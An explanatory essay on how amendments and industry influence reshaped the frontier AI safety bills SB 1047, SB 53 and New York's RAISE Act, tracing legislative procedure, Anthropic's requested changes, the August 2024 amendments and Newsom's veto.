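# How industry influence reshaped AI safety bills through amendment: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

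## What the bills tried to do, and where a bill can be changed

Frontier AI safety bills aim to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models, such as help with building a biological weapon or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California and New York passed three of them. California's governor vetoed the first, SB 1047, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law. Amendments removed some of the duties that each bill would have placed on AI developers.

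An industry that dislikes a bill can try to defeat it or change its text. The veto of SB 1047, the most famous event in this history, stopped only one bill. AI companies now live under the two laws that passed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and amendments shaped both. Which mattered more for AI safety bills, the defeat or the amendments? Industry's influence is hard to judge because legislators also drop rules they come to think won't work, and a bill narrowed for that reason can look exactly like one narrowed by lobbyists.

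*The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes SB 1047 as the first state or national bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. Congress had passed no comparable law, which left regulation of these risks mostly to the states. In mid-2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation.

### The tools

In all of these bills, a frontier model is an AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 1047 added a second test, a training cost above $100 million. A legislature can regulate the company that builds such a model in about eight ways. The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used all eight, so it is a good example.

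Liability makes a developer answerable in court for harm that results from breaching a duty. SB 1047's central duty was reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, which means acting as a reasonable person would in the same position. The state attorney general could sue for damages, and the court would consider the quality of the developer's safety plan, how closely the developer had followed it, and how the plan compared with those of companies with similar models.

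A pre-deployment duty requires a developer to do something or meet a standard before it releases a model. SB 1047's duties started before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. (The bill called this a "safety and security protocol.") Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

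A deployment prohibition makes a developer hold back any model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm.

The remaining five tools concern information and enforcement. Third-party audits require a developer to let an outside body check whether it has followed its duties or its own safety framework; SB 1047 required one every year. Incident reporting requires a developer to tell the state when something has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report. Publication requires a developer to make its safety framework public, usually with trade secrets blacked out. Whistleblower protection forbids a developer to stop employees from taking safety concerns to the state or to punish them for doing so. The last tool is fines. SB 1047 capped its main fine at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power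 used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, and reserved it for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

The most important distinction is between transparency requirements and the rest. A transparency requirement obliges a company to publish or report information, but not to reach a given level of safety. If a company publishes a mediocre safety plan and follows it, it has probably complied with a law that contains only transparency requirements, whereas under a duty of reasonable care a court could decide that the plan itself wasn't good enough. By July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer were describing state bills as moving away from liability and toward transparency, partly in response to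 the fight over SB 1047, although New York's bill still had a deployment prohibition at that point.

### Three bills and their outcomes

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills, SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, also Democrats, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The dates below come from pages on three bill-tracking services: FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* for SB 1047, LegiScan's *CA SB53* for SB 53 and BillTrack50's *NY S06953* for the RAISE Act.

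| Bill | Introduced | Cleared both houses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | February 7, 2024 | August 29, 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | January 7, 2025 | September 13, 2025 | Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | March 27, 2025 | June 12, 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025; legislators rewrote it in early 2026 |

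SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, a year before the New York law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Both laws put their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

### How a bill changes in California

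In each house, a California bill goes through a policy committee, the appropriations committee and the floor, and its text can change at every stage. LegiScan's log lists seven changes to SB 53 in a little over eight months, which together cover every route for changing a bill.

A bill goes first to policy committees, which specialize by subject and consider whether it is a good idea. Before a hearing, the bill's author can submit author's amendments. According to the California State Assembly's *Glossary*, the committee chair signs these, and the house can adopt them without a committee hearing or recommendation. Wiener did this for SB 53 in February and July 2025. At the hearing, the committee can adopt its own amendments by roll call, which the Assembly calls "hostile" if the author doesn't support them. Policy committees amended SB 53 in March and July.

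The label "author's" shows only who submitted an amendment. The idea may have come from the author, a company, an advocacy group, or a chair who made it a condition of voting yes.

The bill then goes to the appropriations committee, whose official job is to review its cost. If the bill would cost the state more than a low threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly, as little as $50,000 in the Senate), the committee generally puts it on the suspense file, which the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, calls a "holding pen." Twice a year, each house's committee announces in one rapid hearing which bills move on and which are dead for the year. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules* allow no testimony at this stage, and the bill's author need not attend.

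Most bills survived the suspense file in May 2026, despite its reputation as a place where bills die. The two committees killed 90 of 332 bills in the Senate and 169 of 637 in the Assembly, a little over a quarter in each house, according to CalMatters (2026), a news outlet that covers the state capitol. The Budget & Policy Center adds that bills often come off the file with amendments. The amendments needn't have much to do with money. In the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026), one bill on election notices passed on condition that candidates certify a ballot form under penalty of perjury, and I don't see how that would save money. SB 53 went onto the suspense file in both houses and came off amended both times.

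CalMatters (2025) reported that, for most bills, only lobbyists, a few staffers, lawmakers and the governor's policy team will know exactly why a bill died. Chris Micheli, a lobbyist with a bill on the file, described the work as talking with committee staff, members and, above all, the chair. Lorena Gonzalez, a former chair of the Assembly committee, thinks it is unfair to call the process "secretive" because anyone can read the committee's cost estimates and analyses and weigh in. She has a point about costs, but readers can't learn from a cost estimate who asked for a change in policy.

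Of the 2,403 bills that died in California's 2023–24 session, a majority of lawmakers voted "no" on just 25. The rest left even less evidence of what happened than a quietly amended bill, which has two printed texts that anyone can compare.

The bill then goes to the floor, where members can amend it again. To pass, it needs 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly or 21 in the 40-member Senate. The Assembly made the last amendments to SB 53 at this stage, on September 5, 2025. It sent the amended bill back to its privacy committee, which approved it 12 to 1 on September 11, and the full Assembly passed it 59 to 7 the next day. When the second house has changed a bill, the first house must accept the changes in a concurrence vote. The Senate did so 29 to 8 on September 13, eight days after the last amendments.

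The bill goes last to the governor, who normally has 12 days to act, or 30 at the end of a session, according to the City of Cupertino's *How a Bill Becomes Law in California*. He can sign the bill, let it become law without his signature, or veto it. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but this almost never happens. He can cut items of spending but can't otherwise change the text, so a California governor who wants different wording has to get it before the last vote, or veto the bill and hope for a better one next year.

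### How a bill changes in New York

New York bills also go through committees and floor votes, and the state's numbering system makes amendments easier to track. Each time legislators amend a bill, the new printed version gets a letter after its number, A for the first amendment, B for the second and so on, according to the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*. BillTrack50 dates the RAISE Act's three versions to March 27, June 3 and June 10, 2025. Both houses passed the B version on June 12.

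In New York, the governor has ten days, excluding Sundays, to decide on a bill once the legislature sends it to her, but in practice the legislature sends bills when she asks for them. It passed 856 bills in 2025 (New York State Assembly, 2026), too many to review in ten days. *The Bill Passed*, a guide by the government watchdog group Reinvent Albany, explains that the governor's office calls for the uncontroversial bills first and leaves the most contentious for last, sometimes until New Year's Eve. While a bill waits, as the RAISE Act did for just over six months, her staff consult supporters and opponents.

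During that wait, the governor and legislators can agree on a chapter amendment, a change to the bill made as a condition of her signature. The legislature then enacts the change as a separate bill, usually between January and March. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) gives a hypothetical example. The legislature cuts the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the cut but doesn't want headlines about a veto, so she signs it in exchange for a second bill that sets the limit at $12,000.

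These negotiations usually involve the governor, the leaders of both houses, the bill's sponsors and their staffs. Lobbyists, advocates and state agencies try to influence them from outside, but the public can't attend. The resulting amendments range from correcting a section number to reversing the original bill's purpose. The deal is informal and has no legal force, although Reinvent Albany knows of no chapter amendment that anyone has stopped or vetoed. The original text is the law until the second bill takes effect.

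The two states differ in when bargaining over a bill's wording can happen, which matters a good deal for lobbying. In California it has to finish before the final vote, while in New York a round of it can start after both houses have voted, when the sponsors risk losing a bill that has already passed.

### One edit, several possible reasons

Dilution is any change that weakens a bill's requirements, narrows its coverage or reduces the penalties for breaching it, whatever the motive. You can find it by comparing two versions of the bill. Policy learning is changing a rule because of new evidence or arguments about what works, while political learning is changing it because of new knowledge about what can pass. Both depend on the reasons for a change, which aren't recorded in the bill's text.

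A hypothetical bill would require elevator companies to report every brake fault to the state within 24 hours. Halfway through the session, its sponsor changes the deadline to ten days.

Perhaps inspectors told her that it takes a week to tell a bad brake from a bad sensor, and that a 24-hour rule would cause too many false alarms. That would be policy learning. Or perhaps the appropriations chair told her that the bill didn't have the votes, and she accepted the change to get it passed, though she still believes in 24 hours. That would be political learning. Or perhaps she learned nothing and did a favor for an elevator company in her district. In all three cases the edit is the same, and it dilutes the bill because it gives the companies nine more days.

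In real cases, the reasons mix. The elevator trade association might be the one to bring up the sensors, and it might be right. Companies know things about their own machines that legislators don't, so a request from industry doesn't prove that the reason for it was bad. And even when a letter makes a good technical argument, legislators may have changed the bill for another reason.

For any change to a bill, it helps to ask what it altered, who asked for it, what reason they or the legislator who accepted it gave, and whether anything else in the bill got stronger in return.

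Readers can answer the first question almost completely from the printed versions. The second is often the hardest. When CalMatters asked Corey Jackson, a California assemblymember, who had killed his child tax credit bill on the suspense file, he answered, "You don't know in many cases." For the third, it helps to ask whether the stated reason justifies an edit of that size. Trouble with sensors is an argument for a longer deadline, but not for dropping the reports altogether. The fourth is needed to count gains as well as losses. If the elevator bill's sponsor accepted ten days in exchange for doubling the fine for missing them, whether that was a good trade depends on how often companies would have missed the deadline.

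## Amendments before passage: SB 1047 in 2024

Legislators amended SB 1047 at least nine times between March and August 2024, including five times after it reached the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). In June an Assembly committee made the bill stricter in most respects. In August Wiener, its author, loosened it, about three weeks after the AI company Anthropic requested many of the same changes in writing.

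### The first design

According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the bill as introduced would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to review AI developers' yearly reports and publish summaries. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the March 20 version, describes the rest of the early design.

Before training a frontier model (a "covered model" in the bill), a developer had to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination." This required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. The developer also had to leave a margin for error and allow for changes others might make to the model after training. A developer that met this test certified this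 to the new division under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

A developer that couldn't meet it had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, write a safety framework and follow all "covered guidance." This included government guidance, industry best practices, standards from standard-setting bodies, and practices generally recognized by experts in academia and nonprofits. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or even start training it.

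The state could fine a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, without showing that anyone had been harmed. A court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model only if the state showed harm or an imminent risk to public safety. By the end of August, amendments had largely reversed these requirements, so that the state had to show harm or imminent risk to obtain a fine but not to obtain a court order.

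A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they couldn't know whether a model was safe without training and testing it, but couldn't train it until they had declared it safe. Committee staff answered that the coalition had misread the bill. They said a developer only had to determine whether it could make the declaration, and if it couldn't, it could still train the model with the safeguards in place. Staff expected most developers to be in that position.

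The coalition had more success with its complaint about covered guidance, arguing that nobody could tell what would count as "industry best practices" or as a standard-setting organization. Staff agreed that the language was "arguably overly vague," and Wiener promised to work on it.

### Spring changes in the Senate

The April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) made only small fixes, mainly a new definition of artificial intelligence that the Judiciary Committee had drafted. The Legislature's April 16 version renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, so a developer could skip it and accept the duties. It also made the bill stricter by extending the penalty of perjury to the certificates of compliance that developers had to file every year.

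The same version shortened the list of covered guidance. It removed guidance from standard-setting bodies, as the trade coalition might have hoped, along with practices recognized by academic and nonprofit experts. It kept "industry best practices", although the coalition had singled out that phrase as unclear. Keeping it was an odd choice if the aim was clarity, and it left the companies' own practices as the main standard outside government.

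By June 5 the bill covered fewer models. Early versions had included any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, so that the law would keep up as training became more efficient. Both the trade coalition and the committee's staff had found this test unclear, and amendments replaced it with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings commentary, attributes the change to the falling price of computing power, which would in time have brought small companies under a threshold based only on operations. Such a threshold would also have continued to cover powerful models as they became cheap to train, which the amended bill would not.

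The amendments also changed the test for an exemption. Instead of ruling out the possibility of a hazardous capability, a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had none. The amended bill specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

### Open-source developers

SB 1047 worried open-source developers, who publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and modify the model. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, which nobody can do to a copy on someone else's computer. Open-source developers also feared being held responsible for whatever other people did with their models. That fear had a basis in the May 16 version, under which, as Brookings noted, one company could alter another's model indefinitely without ever becoming responsible for it.

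The June 5 version dealt with both fine-tuning and the shutdown duty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) preserves its wording in marked-up text. Responsibility passed to anyone who fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on new data, with more than a quarter of the computing power used to train the original. The shutdown duty no longer covered copies held under a standard, non-negotiated license, the kind open-source developers usually use. The Chamber of Commerce acknowledged "important steps" but called the new exclusions hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient."

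### The Assembly privacy committee makes the bill stricter

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21. The Assembly's privacy committee heard it on June 18 and rewrote much of it. The committee's staff largely dismissed the opposition's objections, writing that the bill's requirements "are not onerous" and broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

The committee abolished the limited duty exemption. The Chamber of Commerce had by then repeated its catch-22 argument using the new term, and this time the staff agreed that developers were in an impossible position. The staff also thought it made little sense to presume that very large models were risky and then exempt some of them entirely. The industry's complaint therefore led to a stricter bill, under which every developer of a frontier model would have to write a safety framework and assess the model's risks.

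Staff had also found several loopholes. The definition of "developer" excluded anyone who counted as a computing cluster, so a company that bought its own cluster might have escaped the bill. Copies of a model were exempt from most duties, so a developer could have avoided those duties by copying its own model onto other hardware and using the copy. The bill also excluded harms that someone could have caused without AI. A stabbing spree by a robot might not have counted, because a person could have done the same with a knife. The committee closed the first two loopholes and narrowed the third exclusion to cover only information that was already public.

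The bill's existing text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Committee staff looked the word up in a dictionary and concluded that it might only require a developer to try its best. The committee replaced it with a plain prohibition on deploying such a model. It also made third-party audits compulsory, so that from 2028 a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a frontier model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, had asked in the spring for independent audits so that companies wouldn't be "grading their own homework."

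Two edits instead loosened developers' duties, and the staff's account of the amendments mentions neither. One removed the duty to refrain from training a dangerous model, leaving only a duty to take "other reasonable measures" against unreasonable risks. The other required developers only to "consider" guidance from government and standard-setting bodies, where the bill had previously required them to implement all covered guidance.

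The committee had more trouble with fine-tuning. It set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, above which a fine-tuned model would count as a new one and whoever fine-tuned it would become responsible for it. That is nearly a third of the computing power needed to make a frontier model. Staff doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much further training. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), according to a leaked estimate, while OpenAI's guidance suggested that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning could start to change how a model behaved. In response, the committee let the Frontier Model Division adjust the thresholds from 2027, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models.

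The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill on July 2, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), and another version followed the next day. The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which has a suspense file.

### Anthropic's letter

On July 23 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired that committee, taking a "support if amended" position. Anthropic didn't support the bill as it stood but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the bill.

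Anthropic accepted that AI could cause catastrophes and that companies lacked enough incentive to prevent them. It objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a company for large penalties because its safety framework fell short of a standard, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew enough to set such standards, and that a state agency with no experience building these models could easily require the wrong things. Its own framework had taken its leaders months to write, and the company found many ambiguities the first time it applied the framework to a product.

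Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would have to write and publish a safety framework, but they could decide what went in it. If a catastrophe then happened and a weak framework had contributed to it, the company would share liability even if somebody else had directly caused the harm. Anthropic argued that courts don't blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses it to plan an attack, because the manufacturer had no way to stop him, but that an AI developer can train its system to refuse and so has a duty to try. The Chamber of Commerce held nearly the opposite view, that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm.

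### The amendments of August 15

Wiener replied with a set of author's amendments. Nathan Calvin explained each change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors (in California, outside groups that back a bill from the start), so his account gives the reasons the bill's supporters wanted to make public. The amended text appeared on August 19, and final edits followed on August 22.

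Until August, a developer's safety framework had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer wouldn't produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended bill instead required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. This shifted the standard from the evidence about the model to the developer's conduct. The two standards can give different results when nobody knows how to test for a danger. A company that ran the best tests available might well have taken reasonable care and still be unable to provide much assurance about its model.

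Calvin argued that models can behave in unexpected ways, that no one can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in negligence law. Brookings judged that the old standard was probably more demanding, but that courts have hundreds of years of practice with reasonable care. It expected the change to bring less rigor about safety and more legal certainty.

After the amendments, the state could fine a developer only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk to public safety, though the harm didn't have to be catastrophic. Fines also shrank between June and the final text, because the percentages now applied only to the cost of computing power rather than to all development costs except labor.

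Brookings called this the most significant amendment and described it as barring the attorney general from suing until critical harm had happened or was imminent. But the text the California Legislature passed let the attorney general sue over any violation and seek a court order, and it dropped the earlier requirement that such orders involve harm or imminent risk. According to Calvin, California law already limits these orders to acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable." The bill also no longer listed shutdown and deletion as orders a court could issue.

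The amendments replaced certificates signed under penalty of perjury with "statements of compliance" that developers would file with the attorney general. Existing civil law on false documents would apply to the statements.

The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division. They transferred its power to adjust the computing thresholds, its safety guidance and its oversight of auditors to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. They dropped some of its other duties, such as publishing anonymized reports of safety incidents and advising the attorney general on possible violations. Calvin attributed the change to stakeholders' worries about "excessive institutional overhead."

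Under the amended bill, anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a frontier model would have no duties, and no agency could change that figure. This protected small companies but may have left a gap. The original developer stayed responsible for derivatives of its model, and the final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this made nobody responsible for a cheaply altered copy, though a court might have read the clause differently. Cheap alterations are the main concern. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open-source model in 45 minutes for under $2.50.

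Several smaller edits helped developers. One required them to record their specific tests before releasing a model instead of before training it, because testing changes as the work goes on. Another removed a rule that would have made developers and cloud companies charge uniform prices. A third limited a developer's responsibility to harms that its model had "materially" enabled.

### What got stronger

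Before the August amendments, the bill would have required developers to send their safety frameworks and audit reports to the Frontier Model Division. The amended bill instead required them to publish both, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and to show the attorney general the full versions on request. This was a gain for outsiders, although Anthropic had also asked for the frameworks to be published.

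The rules for auditors became stricter. The Government Operations Agency would write binding regulations for them, where the division could only have issued guidance, and the attorney general could seek penalties against auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. Audits would also start in 2026 instead of 2028. In exchange, developers no longer needed an auditor's certificate before release, a requirement the privacy committee had added in June. An annual audit could reveal past violations but could not delay a release.

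The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. The exception for public information was narrowed to what an ordinary person could reasonably find, so a model that pieced together a bioweapon recipe from obscure virology papers would not be exempt. Calvin also listed the public release of whistleblower complaints as a change, but the March version already allowed the attorney general to release them.

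### Anthropic's requests and the final text

The table sets each of Anthropic's requests beside the bill that the legislature passed.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final text did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the quality of a safety framework a factor in judging reasonable care | Made it one of four factors | Met |
| End the uniform pricing rule | Ended it | Met |
| Remove perjury and other criminal terms | Removed them | Met |
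| Have developers publish a redacted framework instead of filing it with the division | Required publication, plus full access for the attorney general | Met |
| Make sure outsiders can test a model before the release duties apply | Exempted "reasonable evaluation" | Met |
| Before harm, act only on a missing or ignored framework, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophe | Ended fines without harm or imminent risk; left court orders possible for any violation | Partly met |
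| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and give an existing agency power only to raise the thresholds | Abolished it, but gave the agency guidance and audit rules too | Partly met |
| Ask for less exact and repeatable testing plans | Moved the record of tests to before release, but kept it detailed enough to repeat | Partly met |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Set a floor of $10 million alongside the computing threshold | Partly met |
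| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Named neither | Partly met |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Kept them in, but let them use the developer's own reporting process | Partly met |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the framework | Protected reports of any breach of the safety duties, and of dangerous models in general | Not met |
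| Drop the identity checks that cloud companies must run on large customers | Kept them | Not met |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations, and cut the catch-all category of harm | Kept the catch-all; made an exception only for conflicts with federal contracts | Not met |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept 72 hours | Not met |

By this count, the legislature met five of the fifteen requests in full, six in part and four not at all. The requests aren't equally important, though, and the legislature met most of the major ones at least in part.

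The amendments restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked. Its detailed list of proposals would have let the state act against a company that failed to implement its own safety framework, even if no harm followed. The final text allowed no fine in that case. In its summary, Anthropic described a narrower proposal that limited early enforcement to "honesty and transparency," which could have misled a hurried reader.

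The trade associations had more mixed results. The Chamber of Commerce had objected to criminal liability, the shutdown duty and unclear guidance, and by August it had won some concession on each. But it also wanted the state to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the models, and to wait for federal standards. Wiener agreed to neither, although state guidance would have to be consistent with federal guidance. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, had called the dangers "speculative fiction," an objection that amendments could do little to address.

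### A skipped test

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that outside biologists will check, before release, whether the model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. On release day the biologists are still busy with another client, and the company releases the model without the check. Nobody is harmed. The company spent $100 million on computing power for training and $20 million on data and other non-labor costs.

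Under the June text, the company has broken its duty to implement the framework as written. The state can seek a fine of up to $12 million, which is 10 percent of $120 million. The chief technology officer commits perjury if he or she then certifies that the company has complied, knowing that it skipped the test.

Under the final text, the company has broken the same duty, but the state can't fine it unless the attorney general shows that the missing test created an imminent risk to public safety. The attorney general can also ask a judge to order the test by showing a threat of irreparable injury. The auditor has to record the breach in the annual report, and the company has to publish a redacted copy. An employee who tells the attorney general about the missing test has legal protection. The company may be embarrassed, but it will probably face no financial penalty.

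If someone later uses the model to grow the virus and people die, the company faces a fine of up to $10 million plus damages, and the skipped test will count heavily against it in court.

Brookings concluded that the change "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. The bill addressed rare disasters, and penalties imposed only after a disaster have weaknesses. The damages could exceed everything the company owns, and a company that doesn't believe in the danger won't fear the penalty. Anthropic had seen an advantage in letting honest skeptics decline, "at their own peril," to guard against risks they didn't believe in, but other people would bear most of the harm.

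Anthropic's reasons for deterrence were good arguments against prescribing what a framework contains. If experts disagree about which tests work, a state that fines companies for choosing the wrong test may well make things worse. But that disagreement is no reason to excuse a company that ignores the framework it wrote.

### Faults in the bill and false claims about it

The sponsors presented the August changes as corrections, and some clearly were. It made little sense to ask for an exact list of tests months before a model existed. Widespread misconceptions about the bill were another reason for changing the text. Brookings examined four of them and argued that legislators had changed the bill partly to accommodate them.

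The bill required only reasonable assurance that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and it expressly disclaimed certainty. Critics nevertheless said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause one. A group of Caltech researchers correctly called such a guarantee virtually impossible. Brookings thought the critics' false claim had probably helped to get the reasonable assurance standard removed.

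The perjury provision was a similar case. Perjury in California means willfully stating something that you know is false. Y Combinator, a prominent investor in startups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, and Wiener replied, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Prosecutors seldom charge perjury, so Brookings expected removing the provision to make little practical difference. If so, Wiener removed an alarming term from the bill while conceding very little.

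The critics had a stronger case on the shutdown duty. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI researcher at Stanford, warned that this "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI. The privacy committee's staff had already assured the open-source community that developers would need to shut down only the models they controlled. But the committee's text applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives of a model, not to the original model. The August amendments added those words for the original model too.

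The claim that the bill would burden startups and academics was mostly wrong, because almost none of them could spend $100 million on training one model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs," which Brookings attributed to a misreading. The June text did exempt small fine-tuning jobs, because its threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $30 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million. But it set no minimum dollar amount for fine-tuning, and it let a state office change the threshold from 2027. A startup's lawyer could reasonably have worried about that, and the $10 million floor addressed the concern.

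The bill never required a license to build AI, though opponents also talked of one. Wiener told a hearing that developers wouldn't need the state's approval to build or release a model, according to a transcript from CalMatters.

### What the concessions bought

Wiener's main gain was a change in Anthropic's position. On August 21 the company wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was much improved and that its benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain of this. This was not an endorsement, but it was consistent with the July letter, in which Anthropic had promised support only if it got all the changes it had requested.

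No one else of comparable influence in the industry changed position. Lacourt (2024), in *[US] Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges*, reported for the European Audiovisual Observatory that the bill had already caused "quite a stir" at Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, by early summer. Both companies still opposed it after the amendments, as did OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and the main trade groups. Amending a California bill could not have met the objection that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. OpenAI took that position, and the Chamber of Commerce had been arguing for federal consistency since March.

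The amended bill passed both houses at the end of August. Newsom vetoed it a month later, raising concerns about which models it covered. Trade associations had complained since the spring that the bill wrongly treated a model's size as a measure of its danger, but Wiener kept size as the test for coverage through every round of amendments.

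## From veto to transparency law: how liability and release duties dropped out

Newsom's veto on September 29, 2024 ended SB 1047. When Wiener's next AI bill, SB 53, took its full form in July 2025, it lacked SB 1047's most demanding duties. It did not require developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, hold back a dangerous model or keep the ability to shut one down, and it gave the state no power to sue them for damages. Wiener never put these duties in SB 53, so no committee voted to remove them.

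### Newsom's reasons

Most of the criticism in Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) concerns which models the bill covered. It covered models based on the computing power and money spent on training them. Newsom thought this could give the public a "false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill took no account of how people used a model, so it would have covered a frontier model that wrote party invitations but not a small model that decided which patients to admit to a hospital.

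He also wanted regulation to be based on evidence, specifically an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He didn't define the phrase, but it presumably means a study of what AI can do now and how its abilities are likely to develop.

Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters on several points. He shared Wiener's view that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face "severe consequences." He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating national security risks, and thought a California-only approach might well be justified while Congress did nothing.

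Newsom did not criticize the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, the audits or the attorney general's power to sue for damages. His closest complaint was that the bill applied "stringent standards" to basic functions. A redraft based on the veto message would have changed which models the bill covered and kept most of its duties. Wiener instead largely kept the coverage and dropped most of the duties.

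The veto message may not give all of Newsom's reasons. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, noted that the veto came amid "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. A September 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, went further and said Newsom had "buckled under industry pressure," but gave no direct evidence of his motive. It quoted Jim Steyer, founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, as saying, "He needs money from the tech industry." Steyer was talking about whether Newsom would sign SB 53, and having a motive to please the industry doesn't prove that Newsom acted on it.

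The bill's supporters also disputed how stringent its standards were. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a policy, telling people what it is and following it.

### Did SB 53 answer the veto?

SB 53 still covered only large developers, the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticized most. The July 8 version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis *SB 53* (2025), applied to "large developers," meaning companies that had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. This was SB 1047's computing threshold without its test of training cost. A week later the committee added another condition, annual revenue above $100 million. The bill therefore left out small companies even if their models were dangerous, and the attorney general couldn't extend it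 to them without a new law.

The California Chamber of Commerce quoted the veto message to Wiener, arguing that a bill equating size with risk was both too broad and too narrow. The Chamber of Progress criticized a $100 million computing-cost threshold that wasn't in the July 8 text.

Two features of SB 53 responded at least partly to the veto message. First, it regulated companies, whereas SB 1047 had regulated individual models. A large developer's safety framework had to cover its smaller general-purpose models unless the company explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. Second, from 2027 the attorney general could update the definition of a large developer as the technology changed, although SB 1047 had given a state agency a similar power. Neither feature made a company's duties depend on how people used its models.

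A better defense of keeping the threshold is that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light. Under SB 1047, a company with a harmless but very large model would have had to build a shutdown system and pay for annual audits. Under SB 53, it would mainly have to publish documents. Newsom had complained about stringent standards for basic functions, and lighter standards reduce that problem, but they don't address dangerous small models.

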